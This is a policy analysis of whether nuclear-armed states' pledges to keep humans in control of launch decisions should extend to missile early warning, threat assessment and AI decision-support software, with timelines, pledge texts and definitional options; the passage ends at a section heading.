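# Extending nuclear human-control pledges to early warning and decision support

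## How a missile warning reaches a leader who can order a launch

Nuclear command, control and communications (NC3) consists of the sensors, command posts, communication links and procedures a government uses to detect incoming missiles, decide how to respond and send orders to its nuclear forces. Several nuclear-armed states have made launch-decision pledges, which promise that humans will control one part of this process, the decision to use nuclear weapons. Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed that humans should control this decision in November 2024 (Cortino and Murphy, 2026, *The United States' Nuclear Command, Control, and Communications (NC3) Operations*).

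Before a leader can decide whether to launch, satellites and radars have to detect a missile, computers have to turn raw signals into a track, and officers have to judge what the object is and whether the country is under attack. Somebody then has to lay out the possible responses. An upstream commitment would be a promise about these earlier steps. Whether such a promise is workable depends on who carries out each step, how much of it software already does, and how many minutes are available for it.

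Public documents describe the American chain in far more detail than any other. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026), a briefing for members of the US Congress, cites an estimate that the chain contains 250 separate ground, space and airborne systems. Some of them, including the warning radars, also serve missile defense, so a commitment about nuclear warning would affect other military work.

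### From the launch to the attack assessment

A ballistic missile burns its engines only during the first few minutes of flight, called the boost phase, and infrared satellites can detect the heat from orbit. The US Space Force has six satellites for this, the Space-Based Infrared System, and is building their successors. The current satellites detect a launch within minutes of liftoff, according to Cortino and Murphy.

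After the engines cut out, the missile coasts, and large ground radars in California, Alaska, Massachusetts, Greenland and the United Kingdom track it. Hays (2026), in *On the Precipice*, a study for the Federation of American Scientists, notes that the United States has retired its southward-facing radars in Texas and Georgia. If a missile came from the south, there might be no large warning radar in position to confirm the satellites' report.

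Satellites and radars send their data to command centers, where software does much of the first sorting. *Nuclear Command, Control & Communications (NC3)* (Saltini, Mishra and Reiner, 2025), a primer from the Institute for Security and Technology, an American think tank, describes the main functions. If a heat signature or a trajectory crosses a preset threshold, the system raises an alert automatically. Other programs match satellite detections with radar tracks to filter out false alarms, and calculate each inbound weapon's path, likely point of impact and time to target. One missile-defense radar, the AN/TPY-2, uses algorithms to tell a warhead from the objects flying alongside it. Software already does part of threat characterization, the task of judging what a detected object is, where it is going and whether it is hostile.

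People interpret the data that warning systems collect. *Presidential Decision Time Regarding Nuclear Weapons Employment* (Chambers, Warden and colleagues, 2019), a study that Congress requested from the Institute for Defense Analyses, describes human analysts who estimate the scope of a possible attack and weigh the international situation before they trust the data. The arrangement was much the same in November 2026, when *Before the Warning Becomes a Crisis* (Agahi, 2026) described the existing systems as semi-automated and dependent on operators to interpret incoming data.

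Commanders send leaders an attack assessment, a formal judgment of whether the country is under attack, with a stated level of confidence. During the Cold War, the United States made NORAD, the joint US-Canadian air defense command, responsible for sensing and characterizing attacks, and a separate command responsible for executing any response. Hays explains the split as a way to lower the risk of an automatic or accidental launch.

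A high-confidence assessment requires dual phenomenology, which means that two kinds of sensor relying on different physics, typically an infrared satellite and a radar, must report the same event. A fault or forged signal that causes a false report from one is unlikely to cause a matching report from the other at the same time. Chambers and colleagues describe this as a requirement for any warning of an attack on the United States. In the Pentagon's weaker published wording, which Hays quotes, two independent sources help to "ensure the highest possible assessment credibility". An international rule based on the practice would need stronger language. The practice also does not prevent word of a launch from being passed on before a second sensor confirms it. Hays thinks that a report from the infrared satellites alone might be enough to wake the president.

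### The conference, the options and the order

If the warning survives these checks, officials discuss it in a series of conferences over secure lines, according to Hays. Early sessions assess the warning data, a missile attack conference follows if the evidence of a launch grows stronger, and a last one oversees the sending of orders. Senior advisers usually confer before the president joins, and Chambers and colleagues add that some conferences end when the participants find that the warning was false. When they wrote, in the most hurried cases the president would have received the assessment by voice or video link, without the visual aids that a president gets for a hurricane. The Air Force was leading work on a decision-support tool to fill that gap. Decision support covers any tool that gathers information, ranks it or proposes options for a human who decides.

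The president's options are mostly prepared in advance. A military aide who stays close to the president carries the "football", a briefcase that reportedly holds a book of war plans. The Congressional Research Service explains in a separate brief on launch authority that the president can pick one of these plans or, if time allows, ask Strategic Command (STRATCOM), which runs US nuclear forces, to prepare an alternative. Saltini and colleagues also mention software at STRATCOM and NORAD that quickly presents leaders with options and their consequences.

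The president alone decides whether to launch and needs no one's agreement. To give the order, the president confirms his or her identity with codes from a card called the "biscuit". The Pentagon's command center and STRATCOM then put the order into a short encrypted message, which missile, submarine and bomber crews authenticate before they act. Lewis stresses in *Is Launch Under Attack Feasible?* that the president cannot cancel the order if the alarm proves false.

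The table sets out the chain and marks the place where a launch-decision pledge applies.

| Step | Who acts | What software already does | Does a launch-decision pledge cover it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Launch detection | Space Force satellite operators | Raises an alert when heat crosses a preset threshold | No |
| Radar tracking | Space Force radar crews | Calculates path, impact point and time to target | No |
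| Processing | Warning centers | Matches satellite and radar reports, filters false alarms | No |
| Threat characterization | Human analysts | Checks tracks against intelligence databases | No |
| Attack assessment | Senior warning officers | Combines all the warning data into one picture | No |
| Conference and options | President, defense secretary, senior commanders | Displays options and consequences | Only in some wordings |
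| **Decision** | **President** | **None that public sources describe** | **Yes** |
| Order | Pentagon command center, STRATCOM, crews | Composes the authenticated message | Only in some wordings |

The uncertain entries reflect differences in drafting. The 2022 US wording, for example, also covers actions "critical to informing" the president's decision. The table also makes the process look more linear than it is. Chambers and colleagues object to the usual picture of a fast, direct path from warning to launch. In their account, leaders go back and forth between assessing the situation and developing options, and nuclear use is only one possible outcome. For drafters, this means a tool built for warning may still be influencing how the president understands the situation while making a decision.

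### Rules and learned models

Most of the software that public sources describe in this chain is rule-based. An engineer writes the conditions in advance, for instance that a heat source above a certain intensity counts as a possible launch. Another engineer can read the rule, work out what it will do with a given signal, and dispute the threshold.

A machine-learning model gets its behavior from examples. Developers feed it many past cases, such as sensor records of missiles and other objects, and an automatic procedure adjusts the model's internal numbers until its answers fit those cases. Nobody writes down the resulting rule, and it can be hard to say why the model gave a particular answer. The model can pick out patterns that no engineer thought to specify, but it can also go wrong on an event unlike its examples, and no country has sensor records of a real large-scale nuclear attack.

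The US military is moving toward using machine learning in the warning steps. Agahi reports that in 2024 the contractor Northrop Grumman was developing a tool for the Space Force that estimates whether an object is a missile from its speed, shape and altitude, to reduce false tracks. The Pentagon's Defense Innovation Unit has since announced plans for software that would combine satellite, radar and other intelligence and find connections that analysts might miss. Both projects are in the part of the table marked "No".

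### How the minutes divide

According to the Congressional Research Service, a missile launched from Russia could reach the United States in about 30 minutes, and one launched from a submarine nearer the coast in about half that time. If the president wants to fire land-based missiles before the incoming warheads destroy them, the launch will take up some of that time. An article in War on the Rocks allows five minutes for the launch sequence. A 1975 RAND report, published by the National Security Archive (2019), put the time from the president's decision until the missiles reached high altitude at about seven minutes.

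Estimates of the president's decision time also differ. The Congressional Research Service cites analysts who put it at less than ten minutes. Bruce Blair, a former missile launch officer and leading critic of prompt launch, said "roughly six minutes" in Princeton Alumni Weekly's *Bruce Blair on a Nuclear Debate*. The rest of the missile's flight time is left for the steps before the president's decision.

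| Minutes | Land-based missile from Russia | Submarine-launched missile |
|---|---|---|
| Flight time | 30 | 15 |
| Launching US land-based missiles | 5–7 | 5–7 |
| Left for everything from detection to decision | 23–25 | 8–10 |
| President's briefing and decision | 6–10 | 6–10 |
| Left for detection, tracking, characterization, assessment and calling the conference | 13–19 | 0–4 |

These totals are rough because the estimates come from different authors and decades. Brown and Lewis, in *Reframing the Nuclear De-alerting Debate*, allow only two minutes for the US process of launching a land-based missile, which would leave three to five more minutes for the earlier steps. Even then, the submarine case leaves very little time. On the less generous estimates, the process runs two minutes over the time available, even without counting the time anyone needs to look at a screen. Some of the remaining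 time goes to waiting, because satellites can report a missile only once it is in flight and radar can confirm it only once it comes into view. Newer weapons leave even less time, and Chambers and colleagues warn that advanced cruise missiles and fast maneuvering vehicles may escape timely detection.

This time pressure explains much of the military interest in automating the earlier steps. If a machine characterizes a launch sooner, the president and advisers have more time to confer. Hays argues that well-designed AI could provide clearer warning data and so allow longer conferences with more people. He also reports other experts' concern that automated aids at this stage could raise the risk of miscalculation. The same tool can have both effects, and a commitment that simply slowed the machine down would leave less time for the people whose control it was meant to protect.

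### Launch under attack

The deadline in these calculations exists because the United States keeps the option of "launch under attack", which means firing nuclear weapons after warning of an attack but before most of the incoming warheads land. The War on the Rocks article dates the posture to 1979. Hays uses the term differently, for a launch after the first detonations, and calls a launch before them "launch on tactical warning". A negotiated text would therefore need its own definition.

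The pressure to launch early applies mainly to missiles in fixed silos. Chambers and colleagues point out that submarines on patrol are hard to find and bombers can take off, so a president who waited would still have forces to retaliate with. Successive administrations have kept the ability to launch early but have had a policy of not relying on it.

In the Congressional Research Service's summary of the debate, critics want to give up the option to launch quickly. They argue that US warning systems produced several false alarms during the Cold War, and that a president without this option would have to wait for better information. Defenders reply that a president can always wait, and is unlikely to interpret ambiguous data as an all-out attack. They add that the ability to respond quickly helps to deter an attack.

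Chambers and colleagues side with the defenders, arguing in part that every past false missile warning was caught before it came to a presidential decision. That record is good evidence about the people and procedures that caught the errors, but much weaker evidence about a future chain in which a learned model does more of the interpreting. The dispute matters for upstream commitments because a state that gave up early launch would have hours to check a machine's judgment, rather than the minutes available to a state that keeps the option, and could accept strict rules on warning software with little military disadvantage.

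### Russia and China

Much less is public about Russia's chain, including how its officers divide the work with software and whether they apply a strict two-sensor rule. Saltini and colleagues describe the chain as a large system of Cold War origin, broadly similar to the American one, that links hundreds of ground, space and airborne nodes to a single decision-maker. Brown and Lewis put the flight time of American land-based missiles to Russia at under 30 minutes, so a Russian president who wanted to keep the option of early launch would have similarly little time to decide.

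China's system is younger and is changing quickly. According to the latest yearbook of the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute, as summarized in Arms Control Association's *NPT Review Conference Falls at Last Hurdle* (2026), China has advanced its launch-on-warning systems and begun to keep some silo-based missiles at higher readiness. These changes may signal a move toward an "early warning counter strike strategy", in which China would retaliate on warning instead of waiting to be hit first. If so, Chinese leaders are coming under the time pressure that American and Russian leaders have faced for decades.

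Saltini and colleagues note that China's simpler NC3 system also lets it deploy current technology quickly, without having to refit Cold War hardware. The United States would be adding machine learning to a chain whose human checks are decades old, while China may be deciding what its officers do and what its software does at the same time. That would make the next few years an unusually good time to ask Beijing for a commitment to human control in early warning and decision support, though Beijing may find it hard to accept one before it knows what the finished system will need.

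## What the existing human-control pledges cover

Seven of the nine nuclear-armed states have publicly supported some form of human control over nuclear weapons. The Arms Control Association's *"Human in the Loop" and Nuclear Weapons Use at a Glance* (2026) collects statements by the United States, Russia, China, the United Kingdom, France, India and Pakistan, but none by Israel or North Korea. Most of these statements concern the leader's decision to use nuclear weapons. A few also mention actions "critical to informing" that decision, and whether any state has already made a commitment covering early warning or decision support depends largely on what that phrase means.

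An early proposal came from the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, a US advisory body, which recommended in January 2021 that states affirm that "only human beings can authorize employment of nuclear weapons". The proposed pledge was narrow, because a state could automate its whole warning system and still keep it, provided a person gave the final order.

### Texts that include "informing"

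The broader wording appeared in July 2022 in *Principles and responsible practices for Nuclear Weapon States* (2022), a working paper that France, the United Kingdom and the United States wrote for a review conference of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT). Under the treaty, five countries count as nuclear-weapon states and the other members renounce such weapons. The three governments promised that people would keep control of and stay involved in "all actions critical to informing and executing sovereign decisions" about nuclear use. The promise was one of several risk-reduction measures that they thought the whole conference could endorse.

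The paper does not mention AI, so the promise applies to any software, old or new. The three governments also called the promise "consistent with long-standing policy". If that was accurate, it allowed a good deal of automation from the start, because American warning centers already relied on automatic alerts and computed tracks.

The U.S. Department of Defense's *2022 Nuclear Posture Review*, the Biden administration's main statement of nuclear policy, followed in October. It commits the United States to keeping a human "in the loop" for "all actions critical to informing and executing decisions ..." to begin or end nuclear use. The reference to ending nuclear use goes beyond the joint paper, and is useful because a president deciding whether to stop a nuclear exchange also needs reliable information about what the other side has fired.

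The phrase "in the loop" is harder to apply to early warning than "control and involvement". The Arms Control Association cites a 2012 Pentagon definition, under which a weapon system has a human in the loop if an operator must select specific targets and authorize the attack. If a human is only "on the loop", the weapon can act without the operator, but the operator can stop it. A program that merges radar tracks does not attack anything, so the definition doesn't specify what a warning officer should do with its output.

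The Biden administration repeated the policy in an October 2024 framework on AI and national security. The Trump administration has since chosen a less formal "nuclear strategy review" over a new posture review, according to the Arms Control Association's *Digests and Blog* (2026). The current American wording therefore comes from the national report for the 2026 NPT Review Conference, which the United States (2026) described on May 1 as recently released. In it, the United States promises to keep a human "in the loop" for "informing and executing the President's decisions" to start or stop using nuclear weapons.

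The newer text omits the words "all actions critical to." This could broaden the pledge, because officials can no longer exempt an action by calling it less than critical. It could also weaken the pledge, because the older text required a human for each critical action, while a single person somewhere in the process of informing the president might satisfy the newer one. The omission may only be an editor's shortening, but a negotiator should ask about it.

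The 2022 joint wording also appears, almost word for word, in the "Blueprint for Action" from the September 2024 summit on Responsible AI in the Military Domain in Seoul. The United States, the United Kingdom, France and Pakistan endorsed the blueprint. The Arms Control Association does not list China, Russia or India as endorsers. Pakistan is thus the only nuclear-armed state outside the original three that has accepted the "informing" language. The blueprint only calls human control "especially crucial", which is weaker than a promise to maintain it.

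The Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy, a set of voluntary guidelines that the State Department launched in February 2023, originally included the clause as one of 12 proposals. The first version, quoted in the Washington Examiner's *Artificial intelligence should not control nuclear weapons use, officials say*, asked all states to keep humans in control of actions critical to "informing and executing" nuclear decisions. The current version omits the clause, so a government that endorses it makes no nuclear commitment. Kimball, who directs the Arms Control Association, notes the deletion in *Asserting Human Control to Reduce the Dangers of AI and Nuclear War* (2026) but does not explain it. Some later accounts still describe the declaration as if the clause were there.

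### Texts about the decision and the launch

*FY2025 NDAA, Section 1638*, part of the annual US defense act, puts human control into American law, but only for the last steps of a nuclear launch. It begins with a "sense of Congress", an opinion without legal force, in which lawmakers welcome AI as a way to strengthen the security of "early warning networks" and urge particular care that it does not make strategic assets easier to compromise. It then states US policy, which is that AI "should not compromise the integrity of nuclear safeguards", and names three concerns: how weapons function, how crews validate messages from command authorities, and "positive human actions in execution of decisions by the President". None of these involves the information on which the president decides. The policy also uses "should not", where a firm prohibition would normally use "shall not".

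Encode's *U.S. Sets Historic AI Policy for Nuclear Weapons in FY2025 NDAA*, a press release from an advocacy group that helped develop the provision, describes the policy as allowing AI in early warning while humans keep final authorization. The statute is less clear, because strengthening the "security" of a warning network could mean defending it against hackers rather than letting a model judge whether an attack is under way. But Congress did not restrict the use of AI for that judgment either. A Senate proposal, *A bill to provide for limitations on the use of artificial intelligence*, is similarly narrow. It would bar the Defense Department from using AI to execute a nuclear launch, but its nuclear provision covers no earlier step.

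The November 2024 statement by Biden and Xi is narrower than the text Washington had endorsed in Seoul two months before. Both presidents affirmed that humans must keep control over "the decision to use nuclear weapons". According to Kimball, both governments' accounts of the meeting also mention a need to weigh the risks of military AI carefully and develop it prudently. The affirmation of human control therefore covers only the decision itself, and the steps leading up to it are covered only by a general call for caution. The narrower wording may mark the limit of what Beijing would accept, or the leaders may have wanted a short sentence.

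China had accepted somewhat broader language in a text that was not specifically about nuclear weapons. At the first military-AI summit, in The Hague in 2023, it joined more than 50 states in a call to action which noted that AI "can be used to shape and impact decision making". China's November 2025 white paper on arms control focuses again on weapons, calling for humans to take "the ultimate responsibility" and for "all relevant weapons systems" to be under human control, to prevent unauthorized actions. A radar is not a weapon in the ordinary sense, and the stated worry is a weapon acting without orders, rather than a leader giving a valid order because of a false warning.

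Russia was the last of the five NPT nuclear-weapon states to make such a pledge, and its wording is the hardest to interpret. Strategic Simplicity's *Messages from Moscow* (2026), a newsletter on nuclear policy, quotes Russia's national report for the 2026 conference, which states that the president decides on nuclear use and that Russia ensures "decisive human involvement and judgment in the field of nuclear weapons". The newsletter's author knew of no earlier Russian statement of this kind and found it encouraging, especially since Russia had opposed a 2025 UN resolution on the subject. "The field of nuclear weapons" is broad enough to include early warning, but the only detail Russia adds concerns supervision by its highest military and political leaders. Translators disagree on whether that supervision is strict "control" or strict "oversight", so a negotiator would need to work from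 the Russian original.

In its June 2022 Defence Artificial Intelligence Strategy, the British government promised "human political control of our nuclear weapons", regardless of any use of AI in its strategic systems. That promise is compatible with extensive use of AI in early warning. In February 2026 India's foreign secretary, Vikram Misri, told the Conference on Disarmament in Geneva that "decisions regarding nuclear weapons will remain under human control". The plural "decisions" could include those short of launch, such as raising the alert level. Pakistan told the United Nations that it supports "meaningful human control" over decisions to use nuclear weapons. Russia rejects the use of that term in international agreements.

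The last column of the table gives the widest reach that the wording could reasonably bear.

| State | Text | Form | Steps it arguably reaches |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | Joint working paper, 2022; Seoul blueprint, 2024 | Joint statements | Detection through order, for "critical" actions |
| United States | Nuclear Posture Review, 2022 | National policy | Detection through order, for "critical" actions |
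| United States | Section 1638 | Law | Order |
| United States | Biden-Xi statement, 2024 | Joint statement | Decision |
| United States | National report, 2026 | National policy | Detection through order, with no "critical" threshold |
| United Kingdom | Defence AI Strategy, 2022 | National policy | Decision and order |
| United Kingdom | Joint working paper, 2022; Seoul blueprint, 2024 | Joint statements | Detection through order, for "critical" actions |
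| France | Joint working paper, 2022; Seoul blueprint, 2024 | Joint statements | Detection through order, for "critical" actions |
| Russia | National report, 2026 | National policy | Decision; earlier steps if "the field of nuclear weapons" includes them |
| China | Biden-Xi statement, 2024 | Joint statement | Decision |
| China | Arms control white paper, 2025 | National policy | Order and the weapons; warning only if sensors count as "weapons systems" |
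| India | Statement in Geneva, 2026 | National policy | Decision; possibly changes in alert level |
| Pakistan | Submission to the United Nations | National policy | Decision |
| Pakistan | Seoul blueprint, 2024 | Joint statement | Detection through order, for "critical" actions |

Only one of these texts is a law, and it has the narrowest scope. None is a treaty, so any of the governments could change its policy without breaking an international agreement.

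### Does "informing" already include early warning?

The wording supports a broad reading. "Executing" covers everything after the decision, so "informing" has to refer to something before it. In a missile attack, the president's main source of information is the warning chain, so it is hard to say what "informing" would cover if it excluded the attack assessment.

The surrounding passages also support this reading. In the Nuclear Posture Review, the sentence about the human in the loop ends a paragraph that describes how sensors detect and characterize attacks so that the president has "sufficient time to gather information and consider courses of action". The 2022 joint paper has nearly the same phrase about time two items above its promise of human control. The officials who wrote these documents seem to have thought of warning and deliberation as parts of one process.

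The Arms Control Association's *Beyond a Human "In the Loop"* (2024), by Michael Klare and Xiaodon Liang, quotes a description of what "human in the loop" has historically meant, which includes people who check and analyze information from nuclear command systems as well as people who decide on a launch. Klare and Liang nevertheless conclude that the pledges don't address the dangers of AI decision support, because nuclear powers have given so little detail about how they would carry out the pledges.

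The main argument against the broad reading of the pledges is that no state has said which actions it considers critical to informing a decision. According to the Arms Control Association, as of July 2026 there were no agreed definitions or guidelines for AI tools in nuclear operations, and the major nuclear-armed states were not discussing how to put the principle into practice. Each government can therefore set its own threshold. It might treat the final attack assessment as critical but consider a program routine even if it discards thousands of heat signatures before any officer sees them.

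The documents also offer some support for a narrower reading of the pledges. France restated the 2022 commitment in its report for the 2026 conference under a heading about control over nuclear weapons and the "decision of use", which suggests that it associates the commitment with the final decision to use them. The Nuclear Posture Review announces an independent study of nuclear weapons, NC3 and "integrated tactical warning/attack assessment systems", so it names warning separately when it clearly means to include it. This evidence is weaker because Congress set the study's scope.

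American conduct suggests that Washington does not regard its human-in-the-loop pledge as much of a limit on AI. In March 2026 the head of Strategic Command told Congress that AI and machine learning were "now integral" to the command's mission, where they help analyze large streams of data. Within two months the United States repeated the pledge to the NPT conference. Both statements can be true if people still review the software's output.

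The broad reading is better, but it gives less protection than it seems to. It would require people to take part in warning and assessment but would not specify how much they must do. An officer who looks at a machine's conclusion and forwards it within seconds would meet that requirement. Kimball considers the human-in-the-loop principle necessary but insufficient, partly because of "automation bias", the tendency of people under stress to trust a computer over their own judgment.

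A false alarm in 1983 shows why the pledges' wording matters. Soviet systems appeared to detect an incoming American strike, but the officer on duty, Stanislav Petrov, correctly judged that they had malfunctioned and delayed his report, according to the Washington Examiner. Under the Biden-Xi wording, the Soviet Union could have replaced Petrov with a program that passed the alarm on at once, since its leaders would still have decided whether to launch. Under the 2022 joint wording, it would arguably have had to keep a person in his place. But neither text would have given that person time to think or permission to hold back a report. Petrov later told the BBC that there was "no rule about how long we were allowed to think", and none of these pledges contains one.

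The least demanding commitment on early warning and decision support would therefore be to explain an existing one. France, the United Kingdom, the United States and Pakistan could each say which steps they count as critical to informing a decision, and what a person has to do at each of them. In doing so, they might discover that they disagree about what the existing commitment means.

### Three tests for an upstream commitment

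The Congressional Research Service's *Nuclear Risk Reduction* describes risk-reduction measures as information exchanges, operational constraints or transparency measures that are less formal than arms control. States can take them jointly or alone. A pledge covering early warning and decision support would belong in this category, so it would not have to meet the standards of a treaty with inspectors. A state would still have to be able to carry it out, its rivals would have to accept it, and others would have to be able to tell if it were broken.

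A commitment is **feasible** if a state can keep it with the sensors, staff and time it has. A government might promise, for example, that an analyst will confirm every threat characterization. Based on the timings in the previous section, the United States would probably have time to do this for a missile launched from Russian soil, but might not for one fired by a nearby submarine. It would then have to add an exception to the commitment or give up the option of launching early. A commitment also has to remain workable as the state adopts new software, or the state will quietly stop keeping it.

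A commitment is **negotiable** if rivals would make the same promise or at least not treat it as a trick, which depends on what each side already wants. In a 2019 white paper, reprinted in the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies' *Declared Nuclear Policies by NPT NWSs* (2026), China promises never to use nuclear weapons first. If China retaliated because of a false alarm, it would have used them first. Stricter human checks on warning would therefore protect a policy China already has, which is a better starting point for talks than asking it to copy an American practice. Russia is harder to persuade. According to Strategic Simplicity, Moscow maintains that risk-reduction measures cannot achieve anything in present conditions, although it intends to continue several older ones, including notifications and communication lines.

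A state can also act alone, but its own military might not accept a restriction that rivals have not matched.

A commitment is **checkable** if other states could tell that someone had broken it. This is the hardest test for commitments about software to meet. Kimball proposes a freeze on strategic launchers and notes that countries could monitor it remotely with their own intelligence. A satellite can count missile silos, but it cannot show whether a model or an officer decided that a blip was a warhead. Russia is also skeptical of openness in general, and warned in its 2026 report that ill-considered transparency could increase strategic risks.

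States sometimes accept promises they cannot check. France, the United Kingdom and the United States say they do not target their nuclear weapons at any other state's territory, and Russia lists non-targeting among the measures it will continue. Outsiders cannot see where a missile in its silo is aimed. The promise lasts because it demands little of the states that make it, and for the same reason it gives a rival little reassurance in a crisis.

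The tests also conflict. Vague wording makes a pledge easier to negotiate, which helps explain why seven states have endorsed human control, but it also makes the pledge harder to check. Even an inspector with full access to an American or Russian warning center could not report a violation of "human involvement" unless the governments had first agreed on what the humans there were supposed to do.

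## Where older sensor processing ends and machine-learning judgment begins

Before governments can agree on what people in a warning center must do, they have to agree on which software the agreement covers. Recent accounts of American practice seem to conflict. *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Command and Control* (Shanahan 2025) found no evidence that any nuclear-armed state intended to put AI directly into its NC3 systems. In June 2026, *Nuclear Stability in the Age of AI* (Scharre and Depp 2026) reported that nuclear uses of AI were "taking a back seat" at the Pentagon to planning, intelligence analysis and office work. Yet the head of Strategic Command had already called AI "now integral" to the command's mission.

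All of these statements can be true, because the people making them count different things. Strategic Command does much more than warn of missiles. When Shanahan, a retired Air Force general, was writing, the Space Force had already scheduled a machine-learning filter for data from its missile-warning satellites, and he evidently did not count that as AI in NC3. A state could similarly exempt much of its warning software from a commitment, without hiding anything, by calling it ordinary signal processing.

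Software that meets the definition would have to follow rules, which might only require the state to declare it. The definition also matters for stricter proposals. For example, a ban on fully automated threat characterization cannot be applied until someone decides which programs characterize threats.

### What warning computers have long done

An infrared satellite picks up heat from many sources besides missiles, such as sunlit clouds, forest fires and gas flares. Warning software removes most of this background by comparing each new image with earlier images of the same place and keeping what has changed. It then discards anything below a brightness threshold set by engineers. Raising the threshold removes more clouds but may also remove a dim missile. The software then links the remaining bright points across successive images into a track.

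The program can then compare the track with known missiles. A rocket's brightness rises and falls in a pattern that depends on its fuel and engines, dipping, for example, when one stage drops away and the next ignites. The program looks for the closest match in a library of these infrared signatures from past launches.

Computing the trajectory is simpler in principle. Once the engines stop, gravity is almost the only force on a ballistic missile, so its position and velocity at that moment determine where it will land. Engineers can also calculate in advance how far off the prediction might be. For a missile with a range of 10,000 kilometers, an error of one meter per second in the measured speed moves the predicted impact point by about six kilometers. The method fails if the object can steer.

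Software of this older kind can be dangerously wrong. *What happens if AI goes nuclear?* (Messmer, 2025) traces the 1983 Soviet false alarm to sunlight on clouds, which the warning system mistook for five American missiles. The error came from the hardware and software of the day, with no machine learning involved. Petrov doubted the report because he expected an American attack to involve far more than five missiles and knew the system was new, information the computer did not have.

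### What the new software adds

The best-documented addition is the false-track filter that Northrop Grumman developed for the Space Force. *Inaugural “Fight Tonight” Winning Innovation Project Currently in Software Development* (Sodders, 2023) reports that Space Force personnel track more than 6,500 potential missile events a month, which works out to about one every seven minutes. About 1,200 are false for every real one, so a typical month has five or six real launches.

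The filter's developers used logs of past operations to train a model on dozens of features of each track. In a study of more than 100,000 real and false tracks, the model cut the false ones by 80% without discarding a real event. But if the study had the same mix as ordinary operations, it contained only about 80 real events, and a model that misses three in a hundred could have caught them all by chance. The Space Force planned to add the filter to its existing processing software without replacing it, and Reim, in *New Northrop Algorithms To Reduce SBIRS False Missile Tracks By 80%*, says it was due to start running at the satellites' ground stations in 2025.

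Descriptions of the filter differ on what happens to a rejected track. Sodders says the aim is to reduce the number of false events that operators see, and quotes the project's leader, Anita McCorvey, as wanting to prepare the data so that "all they have to do is make the final decision". John Stengel, a Northrop Grumman director, told the trade publication C4ISRNET that the system would mark a track as doubtful and still present it to the operator. An officer could then overrule the model on any track, which would not be possible if the filter removed rejected tracks from the screen.

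In September 2026, the Defense Innovation Unit, which buys commercial technology for the Pentagon, invited bids for a broader project called the "Space Threat Intelligence Synthesis Engine". *Pentagon looks to AI to identify space and missile threats* (Peck, 2026) reports that the software would add live video and classified intelligence reports to the satellite and radar data, and look for "predictive threat behaviors". It would issue alerts with confidence scores within five seconds of receiving data, and preferably within two. The software is supposed to work whether an analyst makes the decisions, a person supervises, or no one is involved. It is also supposed to send its results directly to other machines that automate command and control.

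Peck describes the project mainly as a missile-defense tool for crews who must decide which incoming objects to shoot at. It might never send anything to a nuclear warning center, but missile defense and nuclear warning share sensors. GAO, the audit agency of the US Congress, notes that infrared satellites supply data for launch detection, missile tracking and reconnaissance. Aviation Week's *Golden Dome Czar Sees AI Role To Speed Up Decision-Making* reports that senior officers also expect AI to play a key role in command and control for Golden Dome, the planned American missile shield. A commitment limited to "nuclear" software would not cover a missile-defense program whose output reaches the nuclear chain of command.

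Language models are the least documented part of this subject. In ChinaTalk's podcast discussion *Nukes and AI*, the former White House arms-control official Pranay Vaddi imagines an advanced model in the NC3 system combining intelligence and battlefield reports faster, and perhaps more accurately, than people can. It might also recommend options, for instance by pointing out that other weapons had already destroyed a target. In a September 2025 article, Shanahan considered language models "too brittle, skewed, and opaque" for intelligence analysis that supports nuclear decisions. They have since become much more capable, which weakens the complaint about brittleness more than the one about opacity. Shanahan also worries that these models will influence nuclear decisions from outside the nuclear system, through assessments whose readers do not know that a model helped write them.

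### The case for the new tools

Leaving the warning system alone also has risks. Stengel points out that false tracks increase as satellites multiply and sensors grow more sensitive. An officer who sees 1,200 false events for every real one has good reason to assume that the next one is false. If the filter works as well in service as it did in the study, that officer will have a potential event to judge about every half hour instead of every seven minutes, and can give each one more attention.

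Agahi suggests that machine-learning models could also detect broken equipment in the warning system by looking for odd patterns in sensor readings. Technical failures have caused several past nuclear false alarms, so software that recognized a failing sensor might prevent the kind of accident people fear most from automation.

Supporters also expect the tools to save time. Vaddi argues that even a few minutes matter to a president who has to choose between attacking and riding out an attack. Messmer, who is wary of AI in nuclear decisions, thinks a real gain in decision time could greatly reduce the risk of accidental escalation. In the ChinaTalk discussion with Vaddi, Chris McGuire, who worked on the subject at the White House in 2021, calls the slogan "no AI in NC3" "profoundly wrong" because warning and detection stand to gain so much.

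Amoroso, Mauri and Tamburrini (2026), in *Warfare at AI Speed and the Extended Meaningful Human Control Problem*, doubt that the time savings are real. A model with excellent average accuracy can still be wrong about a particular launch, and it may make mistakes that no person would make. Someone therefore has to check its conclusion before a leader acts on it, and checking is slow when the model's reasoning is hard to follow. If a model does in five seconds what took analysts three minutes, but officers then need four minutes to check its conclusion, the leader has lost about a minute.

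Rare errors also add up. At 6,500 events a month, a model that mistook one harmless track in a million for an attack would raise a false alarm about once every 13 years, and nobody could predict which track would cause it.

This argument is weaker against the false-track filter than against software that interprets an attack. The filter helps mainly in ordinary months, when officers have time to check its work, whereas the interpreting software is most useful in the minutes when nobody has time to check it. A good definition should therefore distinguish the two and let a state adopt a useful filter without much trouble. Three systems are useful for comparing the possible definitions: the old trajectory calculator, the learned false-track filter, and a hypothetical language model that reads sensor and intelligence reports and writes a paragraph for the missile attack conference on whether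 the evidence points to an attack.

### Learned or hand-written

The simplest definition would cover software that learned its behavior from examples, such as the filter and the language model, and exempt software whose rules an engineer wrote, such as the calculator. Messmer cites the inconsistency of learned models as well as their opacity. A rules-based system follows the same logic every time, but people may be unable to reproduce the decisions of a neural network, the kind of learned model behind most current AI.

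Like older sensor processing, a trained network normally gives the same answer to the same data, unless its designers build in randomness, as they do in most chatbots. The network's opacity is a better reason to regulate it than any inconsistency in its answers.

The definition exempts some dangerous software. A hand-written program could declare an attack whenever satellites and radars both reported more than ten missiles, and pass the declaration to the president with no officer involved. The rule would not cover this fully automated attack assessment or the Soviet software of 1983. Yet it would cover machine-learning programs that protect NC3 networks from hackers, which play no part in judging whether a missile is real.

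States could also get around the rule fairly easily. An engineer can train a model and then copy its behavior into a long table of if-then conditions, which looks hand-written but is no easier to understand than the model. The old signature libraries also come from recorded launches, so a skeptical negotiator could ask whether the older software learned from examples too. China might object because the United States and Russia could keep decades-old programs outside the rule, while China, which is building much of its warning system now, would probably have more of its software covered.

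### What the software does

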